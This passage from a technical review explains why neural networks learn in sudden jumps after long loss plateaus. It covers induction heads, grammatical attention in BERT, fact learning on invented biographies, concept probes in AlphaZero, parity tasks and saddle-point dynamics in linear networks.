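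Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One that passed the random-token test also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lists in which a number labelled the type of each entry, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier entries of the right type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to complex tasks, but a few selected heads are not enough to establish how much.

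*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined the transition more closely by training transformers on a small artificial task, in which they learned to label an item using labelled examples earlier in the sequence. The loss dropped suddenly to near zero as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. After training, cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. The same cut reduced performance more earlier in training, which suggests that the network first used a cruder method.

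The length of the text also affects when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task. The time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length, so for long sequences, doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. They also proved that training kept the model's parameters within a 19-dimensional subspace, and found experimentally that three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head.

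### Grammar in a masked language model

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. This training method, called masked language modelling, hides about 15 per cent of the tokens. Researchers had already found that some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun.

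Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied when these heads form and whether the network needs them. They trained BERT models with three random seeds on Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each type of relation, they picked the head that best identified the related word, then calculated the share of words for which its strongest attention pointed to the correct partner. They tested grammar separately with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model answers correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

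In every run, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Attention to grammatical partners rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. As the loss kept falling, the BLiMP score then began to rise sharply. All of this happened within about 3 per cent of the 300,000 steps that Chen and colleagues analysed.

They also checked several other explanations for the apparent jump. The changes remained abrupt when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and when they plotted the curves against the size of the network's parameters instead of the number of steps. The learning rate had finished its initial rise by step 10,000, well before the drop. The mechanism, the loss and the score all changed here too, and the attention pattern appeared before the grammatical ability.

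The order alone does not show that grammar depends on this attention. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalizes attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Training | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
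|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74 per cent |
| Grammatical attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 per cent |
| Grammatical attention penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67 per cent |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75 per cent |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the grammatical ability showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention is necessary for complex grammar. The figures support a weaker claim, because the penalized models still kept about 70 per cent of the normal models' margin over guessing. The penalty may also have made it harder for the network to use nearby words for any purpose, since related words often stand next to each other.

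Rewarding the network for more of this attention left its BLiMP grammar score unchanged and made its predictions much worse. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, the strength of the attention pattern also did not correlate with grammatical ability. The network may need only a certain amount of this attention.

Models that trained with the penalty for only 3,000 steps developed the attention pattern sooner once it was removed, and their final loss was slightly lower than normal. Chen and colleagues suggest that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which the network learns more easily while the penalty applies. In the penalized models, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000. Removing the penalty during that drop produced the worst models on every measure, and removing it much later prevented the jump in grammatical attention.

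The benefit of the short delay is small and less well established than the harm from a long one. Chen and colleagues tried several delays and chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, which biases the comparison in its favour. With longer training, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

### Facts about individual people

A network can also stop improving before it learns any facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and a subject of study. The researchers wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute and, for each person, used 20 in training and kept five for testing. The network could therefore do well on the test only by linking the attribute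 to the person, not by memorizing sentences.

Each person studied one of 100 subjects, chosen at random, so a network that has learned nothing about the individual can do no better than assign each subject a probability of 1 per cent, which gives a loss of about 4.6. Zucchet and colleagues calculated the equivalent baseline for all six attributes together. A loss below the baseline on people from the training data means the network has learned something about them.

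The loss fell quickly to this baseline and stayed there. By then, the network had learned which kind of word belonged in each sentence, but it could not match the words to people. After the plateau, the loss dropped below the baseline and the network gradually began to learn about individuals. The same three phases appeared at other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. In the standard experiment, the network saw about two million biographies of 64,000 people, or 32 per person on average. With twice as many people, it sees each one half as often, so near-proportional growth means that it needed to see each person roughly the same number of times before the plateau ended, whatever the population size. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which a network needs several biographies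 of a person to learn that the attributes belong to that person. They also mention that the network could be near a saddle point.

To predict a person's university, the network has to move information from the name to the place where the answer belongs. Attention to the name increased throughout the plateau, although the loss hardly moved. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the need to develop this attention pattern was holding learning back. They saved a network at various stages of training, then trained a new one from scratch using the saved network's attention maps in place of its own. When the maps came from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau.

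Maps from steps 500 and 1,000 instead slowed learning, more than the maps of an untrained network did. At that stage, attention went mainly to words such as "studied" that reveal which kind of attribute comes next. This helps the network reach the baseline, but it draws attention away from the name.

This is strong evidence that attention caused the plateau in these transformers. But a recurrent network, which carries information from token to token without attention, went through the same three phases. The general obstacle may therefore be learning to connect a name with a later answer, whatever part of the network makes the connection.

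The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others, presumably because the network could build the connection from the people it saw most often and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to 1/i^α, and the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Larger values of α, which make the distribution more uneven, lengthened the plateau again, probably because the network overfitted to a few people.

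But people who appear rarely then take longer to learn. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this by starting with a small group and adding everyone else later. With 128,000 people, the best such schedule reached an accuracy of about 95 per cent. For comparison, they trained another network on only 83,000 people throughout. It learned nearly 98 per cent of their attributes, equivalent to about 63 per cent for all 128,000 people. Most of these experiments used a single seed, so the exact figures may vary, but the difference is large.

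The mechanism that ended the loss plateau had been forming for some time. The network acquired the knowledge itself more gradually, and its accuracy rose from near zero as it linked more names to attributes. At the same stage, it began to give confident but wrong answers about people it had never encountered, so its loss on them rose above the baseline.

Learning was more gradual in experiments with a large language model. According to Zucchet and colleagues, Chang and others found in 2024 that each time the model trained on a fact, the fact's probability rose a little, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Both findings can be true if a network must develop a general way to recall facts before it can store any, and afterwards learns each fact in small steps. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that the same kind of plateau occurs for individual tasks when a network trains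 on ordinary text.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses these to examine possible continuations and choose a move. The network then trains to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games. Each position therefore has a target, as in supervised learning, but the targets come from games played at the program's current level.

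In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied when human chess concepts appear in this network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one concept is 1 if the player to move has two bishops on squares of different colours, and 0 otherwise. They took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for features such as material (the value of a side's pieces), mobility and king safety.

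They then tested whether a simple formula could recover each concept from the network's internal values, known as activations. Such a formula is called a probe. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and the probe is a weighted sum of them:

estimated concept = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + constant

For a yes-or-no concept, an S-shaped curve turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on others. They repeated this for every concept and layer, at many checkpoints over a million training steps. They used the same positions each time, so a probe could not improve merely because the program had started to play different kinds of games.

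Many concepts became readable from AlphaZero's activations at about the same point early in training, when its choice of moves also changed rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. Probes could recover many of the concepts better from the activations than directly from the board, so the network had computed something useful about them.

These concepts are related, however, because Stockfish calculates its overall score for a position from its scores for material, mobility and other features. One change in the network could therefore make several of them easier to read. The network's training on its own games may also have contributed, because better play improves the training data, which could speed up several kinds of learning at once.

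McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation of a position. Early in training, the main predictor was material. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late, so this change was more gradual than the early burst of readable concepts. The study shows rapid changes in the network's internal information and in its behaviour, but it does not identify a mechanism that connects the two. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

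### What "latching onto a concept" can mean

It is tempting to describe these episodes as a network latching onto a concept. The phrase can refer to several events, which may happen at different times:

- **The concept becomes readable.** A probe can recover it from the activations, as with king safety in AlphaZero. The network may compute this information without using it.
- **The output comes to depend on it.** Removing or altering the internal information changes the network's answers. Disabling induction heads in small models provides this kind of evidence.
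- **The network applies it correctly.** It succeeds on new cases that require the concept, such as unfamiliar BLiMP sentences. It might still be relying on a shortcut that happens to work on the test.

Suppose that a probe's accuracy in detecting the two-bishops concept rises from 60 to 95 per cent between two checkpoints, so that the concept has become readable from AlphaZero's activations. To test whether AlphaZero uses the concept, a researcher could alter the activations to switch the probe's output from yes to no, while changing as little else as possible. If the network's evaluation and preferred moves then change as they should when the bishop pair is lost, the concept probably influences its play. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints would show when that influence began.

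*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searches AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans had not already named, and keeps only those that another AI agent could be taught. Four leading grandmasters also studied puzzles based on the concepts. Being teachable is a higher standard than being readable by a probe, because the concept must carry information that another player can use.

The most useful definition of "latching on" to a concept is that, within a small share of the training run, the network's output comes to depend on internal information that tracks the concept. Small models with induction heads come closest to meeting this definition, although their transition took up a fifth of the run. The grammatical attention in BERT appeared faster, but the evidence that BERT's grammatical ability depends on it is less direct. For AlphaZero, the evidence shows only that many concepts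 became readable at about the same time.

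## What changes inside a network while its loss stands still

In the experiments with BERT and invented biographies, attention patterns formed before the abilities they supported. Researchers can study this more closely in the moving-sum task, because they know the best attention map in advance and can measure how much of it the network has learned at every step.

### Attention progress in the moving-sum network

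Each number in the moving-sum answer after the first depends on only two numbers in the list. Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on this task. The network turns each token into a vector that also encodes the token's position. The attention head adds information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. An output layer converts the resulting vector, called the hidden state, into a score for each possible next token.

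Standard attention uses softmax to make the weights positive and sum to 1. Softmax can shrink gradients, and other researchers had blamed it for abrupt learning, so Gopalani and Hu left it out of their main experiment. The plateau still appeared, though it was longer with softmax.

They measured attention progress as

attention progress = (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over the right pairs) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

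Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and a pair (i, j) is right if the answer at i depends on the number at j. The formula uses absolute values because, without softmax, weights can be negative. If the network spread its attention evenly while answering, about 8 per cent would fall on the right numbers.

Attention progress rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run. A good part of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for a quantity like this, which moves during a plateau and tracks the later solution. They have also built progress measures for networks that grok modular addition.

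### Partial solutions and repeated outputs

The network does get one number right during the plateau. It quickly learns the first number of the answer, which is only a copy of the first number on the list. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions in other tasks:

| Task | What the network gets right during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a list, modulo 17 | The first number, which is a copy |
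| Sum of two numbers with up to four digits | The leading digit, which is 0 or 1 |
| Rearranging a list into a given order | The right numbers, in the wrong order |

An earlier paper, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani et al., 2024), found the same pattern in a network that fills in the missing entries of a table of numbers. At first the network just copied its input, including the gaps. Its attention heads became interpretable as it began to predict the missing entries.

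In the rest of the moving-sum answer, the network mostly repeats numbers. Two neighbouring numbers in a correct answer are equal about 6 per cent of the time. In the network's answers, this share rose to about 80 per cent within the first 50 steps, then fell as performance improved. The untrained network rarely repeated a number, so the repetition came from training.

The hidden states changed in a similar way. Gopalani and Hu compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

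similarity = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

Early in training, the average cosine similarity between hidden states at different answer positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. The output layer's only input is the hidden state, so nearly parallel hidden states tend to produce the same token. They traced the collapse to the attention layer, because the vectors at different positions were much less alike before attention than after it. This is probably because attention adds much the same mixture to every position until it learns to select different numbers for each.

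In the running-total task, neighbouring numbers in a correct answer are never equal, yet the network's answers used only a few different numbers and similarity reached 0.8, so the network doesn't simply learn repetition from the data. When the correct answer was the first number on the list repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetition seems to be one of the easiest things for a transformer to learn.

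### Changing the attention by hand

Attention improves before the loss falls. To test whether this improvement causes the fall, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights on the right pairs by a constant. When they used a constant of 10 from the first step, the network found the solution sooner, and similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When they began at step 25, 50 or 75 instead, similarity dropped at once and the network again found the solution early. Constants of 0.2 and 0.5 lengthened the plateau and increased repetition.

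*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result with standard softmax attention. In its task, each output bit depended on a few of the 16 input bits, and the loss fell in a series of jumps. Raising the attention scores at the right positions made learning smooth and almost immediate. Longer inputs normally lengthened the plateaus, but they did not when the scores were raised.

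In a second set of experiments, Gopalani and Hu froze some components of a fully trained network and trained the others from scratch.

| Components taken from the trained network | Plateau in the loss | Peak similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | About 0.95 |
| Embeddings, queries and keys | None to speak of | About 0.45 |
| Embeddings and the whole attention layer | None to speak of | About 0.15 |
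| Feed-forward layer | Yes | Still high |
| Embeddings and output layer | Yes | Still high |

Embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions, can't explain the second and third rows, because the plateau remained when Gopalani and Hu supplied the embeddings without the attention weights.

Together, the two sets of experiments are strong evidence that the slow formation of the attention map prolongs the plateau in this task. The comparison with the feed-forward layer is harder to interpret, because a trained feed-forward layer works on vectors in a particular format, which the new embeddings and attention weights don't produce at the start. The frozen layer may therefore have hindered learning as well as helped it. The experiments also leave open whether representation collapse slows learning or is only a by-product, because every change to the attention altered both.

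### The same symptoms in language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for repetition and collapse in early checkpoints of real language models. They gave each model 100 questions from a science test, had it generate eight tokens for each, and compared the hidden states in the last layer. In four versions of Pythia, the similarity between these states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

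This shows that large models have the same symptoms, but not that they make the same jump. Gopalani and Hu did not show that these models' loss was on a plateau at the time, or that better attention ended the collapse. They also couldn't calculate attention progress, because nobody knows the best attention map for ordinary text. A simpler explanation is that the models may have first lowered their loss by learning which tokens are common overall, since a model that has learned only this makes nearly the same prediction everywhere.

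### Why a parity gives almost no early signal

Progress can also be invisible in networks without attention. The puzzles Michaud and colleagues used, which ask whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even, are parity tasks. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parity tasks, using fresh data in their main experiments. In most of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

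Suppose a string has 50 bits, each +1 or -1, and the answer is the product of bits 4, 17 and 32. A learner that has found two of these bits might guess the product of bits 4 and 17. This guess is right only when bit 32 is +1, which is half the time, so finding two of the three bits is no better than finding none. Of the 19,600 possible sets of three bits, 19,599 score exactly 50 per cent, so the learner can't tell from their scores which bits to change.

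The moving sum is somewhat similar, in that attention that finds only one of the two right numbers lowers the loss very little. Knowing one number rules out only one of the 17 possible answers, which reduces the best achievable loss from about 2.83 to 2.77.

How can gradient descent solve a parity at all? Barak and colleagues show that the gradient contains information that the score does not. Take a single artificial neuron that adds up five bits, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. All weights start at 1, and the correct answer y is the product of the first two bits. With the simple loss −y × output, the average gradient for weight i is

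gradient for wᵢ = −average of (y × xᵢ, counted only when the sum is positive)

For the first bit, y × x₁ equals x₂, because x₁ × x₁ is always 1. x₂ is more likely to be +1 when the sum is positive, and the average is 3/16. For the third bit, y × x₃ is a product of three bits, which is more weakly correlated with the sign of the sum, and the average is −1/16. The first training step therefore raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three.

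Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For strings of n bits, k of them relevant, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n^((k−1)/2) as n grows, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). With four relevant bits, doubling the string's length means the network needs about eight times as many examples.

The relevant weights grow from early on, but the loss doesn't fall visibly until they are larger than all the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. If the labels are random, weights wander, and the distance they cover grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas a steady push moves them in proportion to the number of steps. The measure could therefore distinguish the two cases while the loss was still flat.

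Several results fit a gradual build-up better than the rival explanation that training wanders at random until it happens on the right bits. A random search should succeed early in some runs, but Barak and colleagues looked at a million runs and none finished far ahead of the median. Runs that started from the same parameters also took similar times even when they saw different data. Very wide networks, which make many attempts in parallel, did not learn proportionally faster.

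They also proved a result about a simplified network that multiplies several weighted sums together. If at least three bits matter, the share of training time that passes before the error falls below 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent as the string gets longer. With four relevant bits, the remaining share shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The jump therefore becomes sharper relative to the length of the run, as it does for the reward learner when its starting success rate is lower.

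### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

During the plateau in the moving-sum and parity experiments, the network could not yet do the task. But a network's score can also stay flat when it can already do the task. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports examples in small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The prompt was a short list of numbers that specified an object's size and colour. The models were trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, and were tested on drawing a small blue circle, which they had never seen.

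At first, the models drew something close to one of the training classes when given this prompt. In some of the five runs, they began to draw small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, but in the others they never did.

Park and colleagues then tried two other ways to get a small blue circle from each checkpoint. They exaggerated the prompt, for example by raising the value for blue from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3. Separately, they added a component for "blue" to the network's internal activations. Both methods worked consistently from about step 6,000.

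These interventions seem to reveal the ability rather than create it, since they failed at earlier checkpoints and two different methods began to work at about the same step. Park and colleagues also took the component that processes the prompt from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same step as the other two methods. Later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability the network already had.

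The gap can be much longer. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the models saw no women with hats during training. Changing the models' activations produced hats from about step 500,000, but prompting for a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without hats after two million steps.

Attention progress grew gradually in the moving-sum experiment, but the hidden ability to combine size and colour appeared suddenly, with no visible sign in the loss or accuracy curve. There can therefore be sudden changes as well as slow progress while a curve is flat. Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general have such hidden abilities, but their evidence comes from small image models and simple concepts.

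### Why sparse attention forms slowly

Attention is sparse when it uses only a few of the available positions, as it does in induction heads and in the moving-sum solution. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied why sparse attention takes so long to form. In their task, the input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the answer is a fixed matrix multiplied by the last vector, so the other vectors are irrelevant.

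Their simplified model has one attention score for each position and one matrix, which it applies to the weighted average of the vectors. Attention starts out even, so the last vector has a weight of only 1/T. Under mild assumptions, two numbers describe the whole course of learning. One, w, measures how far the matrix has moved towards the correct one. The other, Δa, is the amount by which the last vector's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and near the start they change at these speeds:

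speed of w ≈ (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

speed of Δa ≈ w / (T√d)

At first, attention does not improve, because w is zero and attending to the right place does not help while the matrix is still useless. The matrix improves slowly, since the useful vector is only a small part of the average. As w grows, Δa grows faster, which in turn makes w grow faster. If one unit of time is T√d, w is 0.1 and Δa is only 0.005 after a tenth of a unit. After a full unit, they are about 1.2 and 0.5. The two keep accelerating each other until the loss drops sharply. The same kind of mathematics describes escape from a saddle point.

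The plateau lasts for roughly T√d, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with both T and d, so doubling the sequence length about doubles its duration. Simulations of the simplified model matched this closely. In a standard two-layer transformer, longer sequences and larger vectors also lengthened the plateau, but it grew as T^0.80 × d^1.29 rather than at the predicted rate.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task that requires an induction head. The network was given a list of token pairs, then the first token of one pair, and had to supply the second. The length of the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it nearly five times as long. This is close to the square law Muşat and colleagues found for context length. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the exponent is so high because the two attention layers must develop their sparse patterns together.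 The patterns did form at the same time, but this doesn't confirm the explanation.

### How repetition shortens the wait

If sparse attention is slow to develop because the relevant token is hard to find, making that token more prominent should speed it up. Zucchet and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The first was to repeat the relevant token within a sequence. If it appears B times, it starts with B times as much attention, and the predicted plateau shrinks from T√d to T√d/B. Plateaus in the simplified model matched this prediction almost exactly.

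The second was to repeat a token across examples. With probability p, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with a fixed one. The model soon learns what to do with this vector, which pushes attention towards the right position, and the better attention speeds up learning for all other vectors. In theory, this divides the length of the plateau by √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With 64 entries per vector and the repeated vector in half of the examples, the plateau should be about four times shorter. The gain also appeared on test data without any repetition. This account fits the biography experiments, where the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

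In the task with token pairs, repetition within the sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across examples up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the network can learn the wrong method. If the queried token appears several times in the list, the network can choose the most frequent second token, which fails when nothing repeats. With large amounts of repetition, test accuracy in some cases began to rise only late in training, much as in grokking. Even in the simplified model, where overfitting is not a problem, uneven data eventually slows learning, so repetition is most useful early in training.

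### What is still unexplained about attention

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention maps form so slowly and how this relates to a task's difficulty. The equations for sparse attention give an answer, but they seem to conflict with the moving-sum experiment. In the equations, the matrix is learned before attention, so starting with the correct matrix should help, but starting the moving-sum network with a trained feed-forward layer did not help.

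The equations partly resolve this conflict. If the matrix is correct from the start, the last vector still has an attention weight of only 1/T, and the loss stays on a plateau for a time of about T. If attention is correct from the start, the matrix learns fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau. So the simplified model also gains more from correct attention than from a correct matrix. But it predicts that a correct matrix shortens the plateau by a factor of at least about √d, and Gopalani and Hu saw no such benefit from the feed-forward layer, possibly because the frozen layer did not match its new inputs.

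*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) argues that attention weights and the values they carry develop jointly, and that freezing some parameters obscures this. Experiments with frozen parameters can show that a network needs good attention to leave the plateau, but they are less informative about how attention forms in ordinary training.

Sparsity alone doesn't determine how long the plateau lasts either. Copying a list is sparser than computing the moving sum, because the network needs to attend to only one number at a time instead of two. Yet Gopalani and Hu found that the plateau for copying was very brief. One possible reason is that attending a little more to the right number immediately improves a copy, whereas attending to only one of the two numbers barely improves the moving sum. An experiment could test this by fixing the number of relevant positions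 and varying how much information each provides on its own.

Attention also can't be the only bottleneck, since the recurrent network in the biography experiments and the simple networks that learned parities plateaued without it. Zucchet and colleagues point out that their equations closely resemble those for two consecutive layers of a network without attention. In both cases, each part learns slowly until the other has made some progress.

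## Saddle points and the learning of one feature at a time

The simplest network in which two layers depend on each other to learn is a linear network. It leaves out the activation function that an ordinary network applies between layers, for example to replace negative values with zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the learning curve of such networks and found that they learn the patterns in their data at different times, starting with the strongest.

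A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one weight matrix and then another, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would learn differently, because in the two-layer network the gradient for each matrix depends on the current values of the other.

### Deriving the learning curve

Saxe and colleagues start from the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. They use singular value decomposition to write this matrix as a sum of patterns, each linking a direction in the inputs to a direction in the outputs. A pattern's singular value s measures the strength of its link. If the inputs name animals and plants and the outputs list their features, a strong pattern might link the difference between animals and plants to moving about or having roots. A weaker one might link the difference between a canary and a salmon to having wings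 or fins.

For one pattern, let p be the strength of its connection from the input to the hidden layer, and q the strength of its connection from there to the output. The network's version of the pattern then has strength a = pq, and its contribution to the loss is ½(s − pq)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

speed of p = q(s − pq)

speed of q = p(s − pq)

Each connection grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

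da/dt = 2a(s − a)

in units where the learning rate is 1. The derivation makes four assumptions:

1. The inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
2. The initial weights already line up with the patterns, and each pattern has its own direction in the hidden layer. Otherwise the patterns would interfere with one another.
3. The two layers start with equal strength. Training keeps p² − q² constant, so two small starting values remain nearly balanced as they grow.
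4. Each step is very small and uses all the training data.

The point where p and q are both zero is a saddle point. Training changes neither of them there, even though increasing both would lower the loss. Close to this point, s − a is almost equal to s, so a grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, like y in the earlier example of x² − y².

### A staircase with three steps

Suppose the data contain three patterns, with s equal to 4, 2 and 1, and each starts at a₀ = 0.001. Solving the equation gives the time at which a reaches half its final value:

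half-learning time = ln((s − a₀)/a₀) / (2s)

The results are about 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5. The total squared error starts at 4² + 2² + 1² = 21. It should drop to 5 when the network learns the first pattern, to 1 after the second and to 0 after the third. But with this start, the drops merge. The strongest pattern reaches 90 per cent of its final strength at about 1.31, and the next reaches 10 per cent by 1.35. The error curve bends between drops but has no real plateau after the first drop.

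A smaller start separates the steps:

| Strength s | Half-learning time from 0.001 | Half-learning time from 0.000000001 | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.2 |

With a starting value of one billionth, the error falls in steps separated by long plateaus. It stays near 21 until about time 2.2, near 5 from about 3 to 4.5, and near 1 from about 6 to 8.5.

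The last column is the same for both starts because the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes ln(81)/(2s), which does not depend on a₀. A smaller a₀ lengthens the wait before the climb, because a takes about 1.15/s to grow through each power of ten between a₀ and s. Starting ten times smaller therefore adds about 0.3 to the wait for the strongest pattern and 1.15 to the wait for the weakest, so the steps are also further apart.

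Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks that started from small random weights, so the second assumption did not hold exactly. The data described 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree like a family tree of species. The networks' learning curves were close to the formula's predictions. A network with an S-shaped (tanh) activation function behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues expect the similarity to depend on the task.

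### How depth lengthens the wait

With L layers of equal strength p, the strength of a pattern is a = p^L. Each layer's speed is now p^(L−1) × (s − a), because it depends on all the other layers, and the product rule gives

da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a)

For two layers, this is the earlier equation. With more layers, the power of a is greater than 1, so the percentage growth rate itself shrinks as a approaches zero. Integrating the equation for small a₀ gives the approximate wait:

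- **Two layers:** ln(s/a₀) / (2s)
- **More than two layers:** 1 / ((L − 2) × s × a₀^(1 − 2/L))

The wait grows with the logarithm of 1/a₀ for two layers and with a power of 1/a₀ for more. The exact equation gives these times for a pattern with s = 1:

| Layers | Half-learning time from 0.001 | Half-learning time from 0.000001 | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
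| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 500 | 1.8 |

Making a₀ a thousand times smaller doubles the wait with two layers but multiplies it by about 32 with four. As the number of layers increases, the exponent of 1/a₀ approaches 1, so the wait approaches being inversely proportional to a₀, just as the two-button on-policy learner's wait is inversely proportional to its initial success rate.

Deeper networks also show the staircase from a less extreme starting value. With three layers and a₀ = 0.001, the patterns with strengths 4, 2 and 1 reach half strength at times of about 2.4, 4.7 and 9.1, but their rises last only 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), Gissin and colleagues established this effect of depth more formally in 2020.

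However, a deep network does not have to learn slowly. The long waits come from multiplying many small weights together. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices on images of handwritten digits, adjusting the learning rate for each depth. When every network started with the same overall strength of 0.001, training time levelled off as depth increased. When the starting matrices were random but preserved the length of every vector, training time did not grow with depth.

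Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the waiting-time law to networks with smooth activation functions. They suppose that the first r layers start with weights of size ε, while the others start at an ordinary size. The time needed to leave the saddle point then depends on r:

| Layers that start small | How the wait grows as ε shrinks |
|---|---|
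| 1 | It stays roughly constant |
| 2 | As log(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | As 1/ε^(r − 2) |

With four small layers, reducing ε tenfold makes the wait a hundred times longer, whether the network has five layers or fifty. This agrees with the formula for linear networks, since a₀ = ε^L when every layer starts at ε. The wait is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between the inputs and the correct answer. Rawal and DeWeese report that their experiments closely match this law. But the law requires the linear correlation to be above zero, so it does not cover parity tasks, in which no single bit is correlated with the answer.

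### Starting from random directions

The second assumption, that the weights already line up with the patterns, is the least realistic. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) replaces it with a random start. One layer begins at zero and the other consists of random directions at right angles to one another, with a small scale set by ρ. The inputs are still whitened.

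Learning then has two phases. In the first, the directions in the network's product W₂W₁ turn towards the patterns in the data, but the product remains so small that the loss doesn't change. The length of this phase stays about the same as ρ shrinks. In the second phase, the patterns grow to full strength, starting with the strongest. After a time of c × ln(1/ρ), the network has learned every pattern with strength s above 1/(2c). At c = 0.25, it has learned those with s above 2, and at c = 0.5, those with s above 1. The order and timing are the same as in the aligned case, so alignment adds almost nothing to the total learning time when ρ is small.

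Alignment is therefore another progress measure, and Martin and colleagues could follow it during the plateau in simulations with 500 input dimensions.

The result also limits when a staircase should appear. If the data contain a few patterns with clearly different strengths, the loss falls in steps. Martin and colleagues analyse very large networks whose data contain a continuous range of strengths, and find that the steps merge into a gradual decline even though the network learns the patterns in order.

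### From one saddle point to the next

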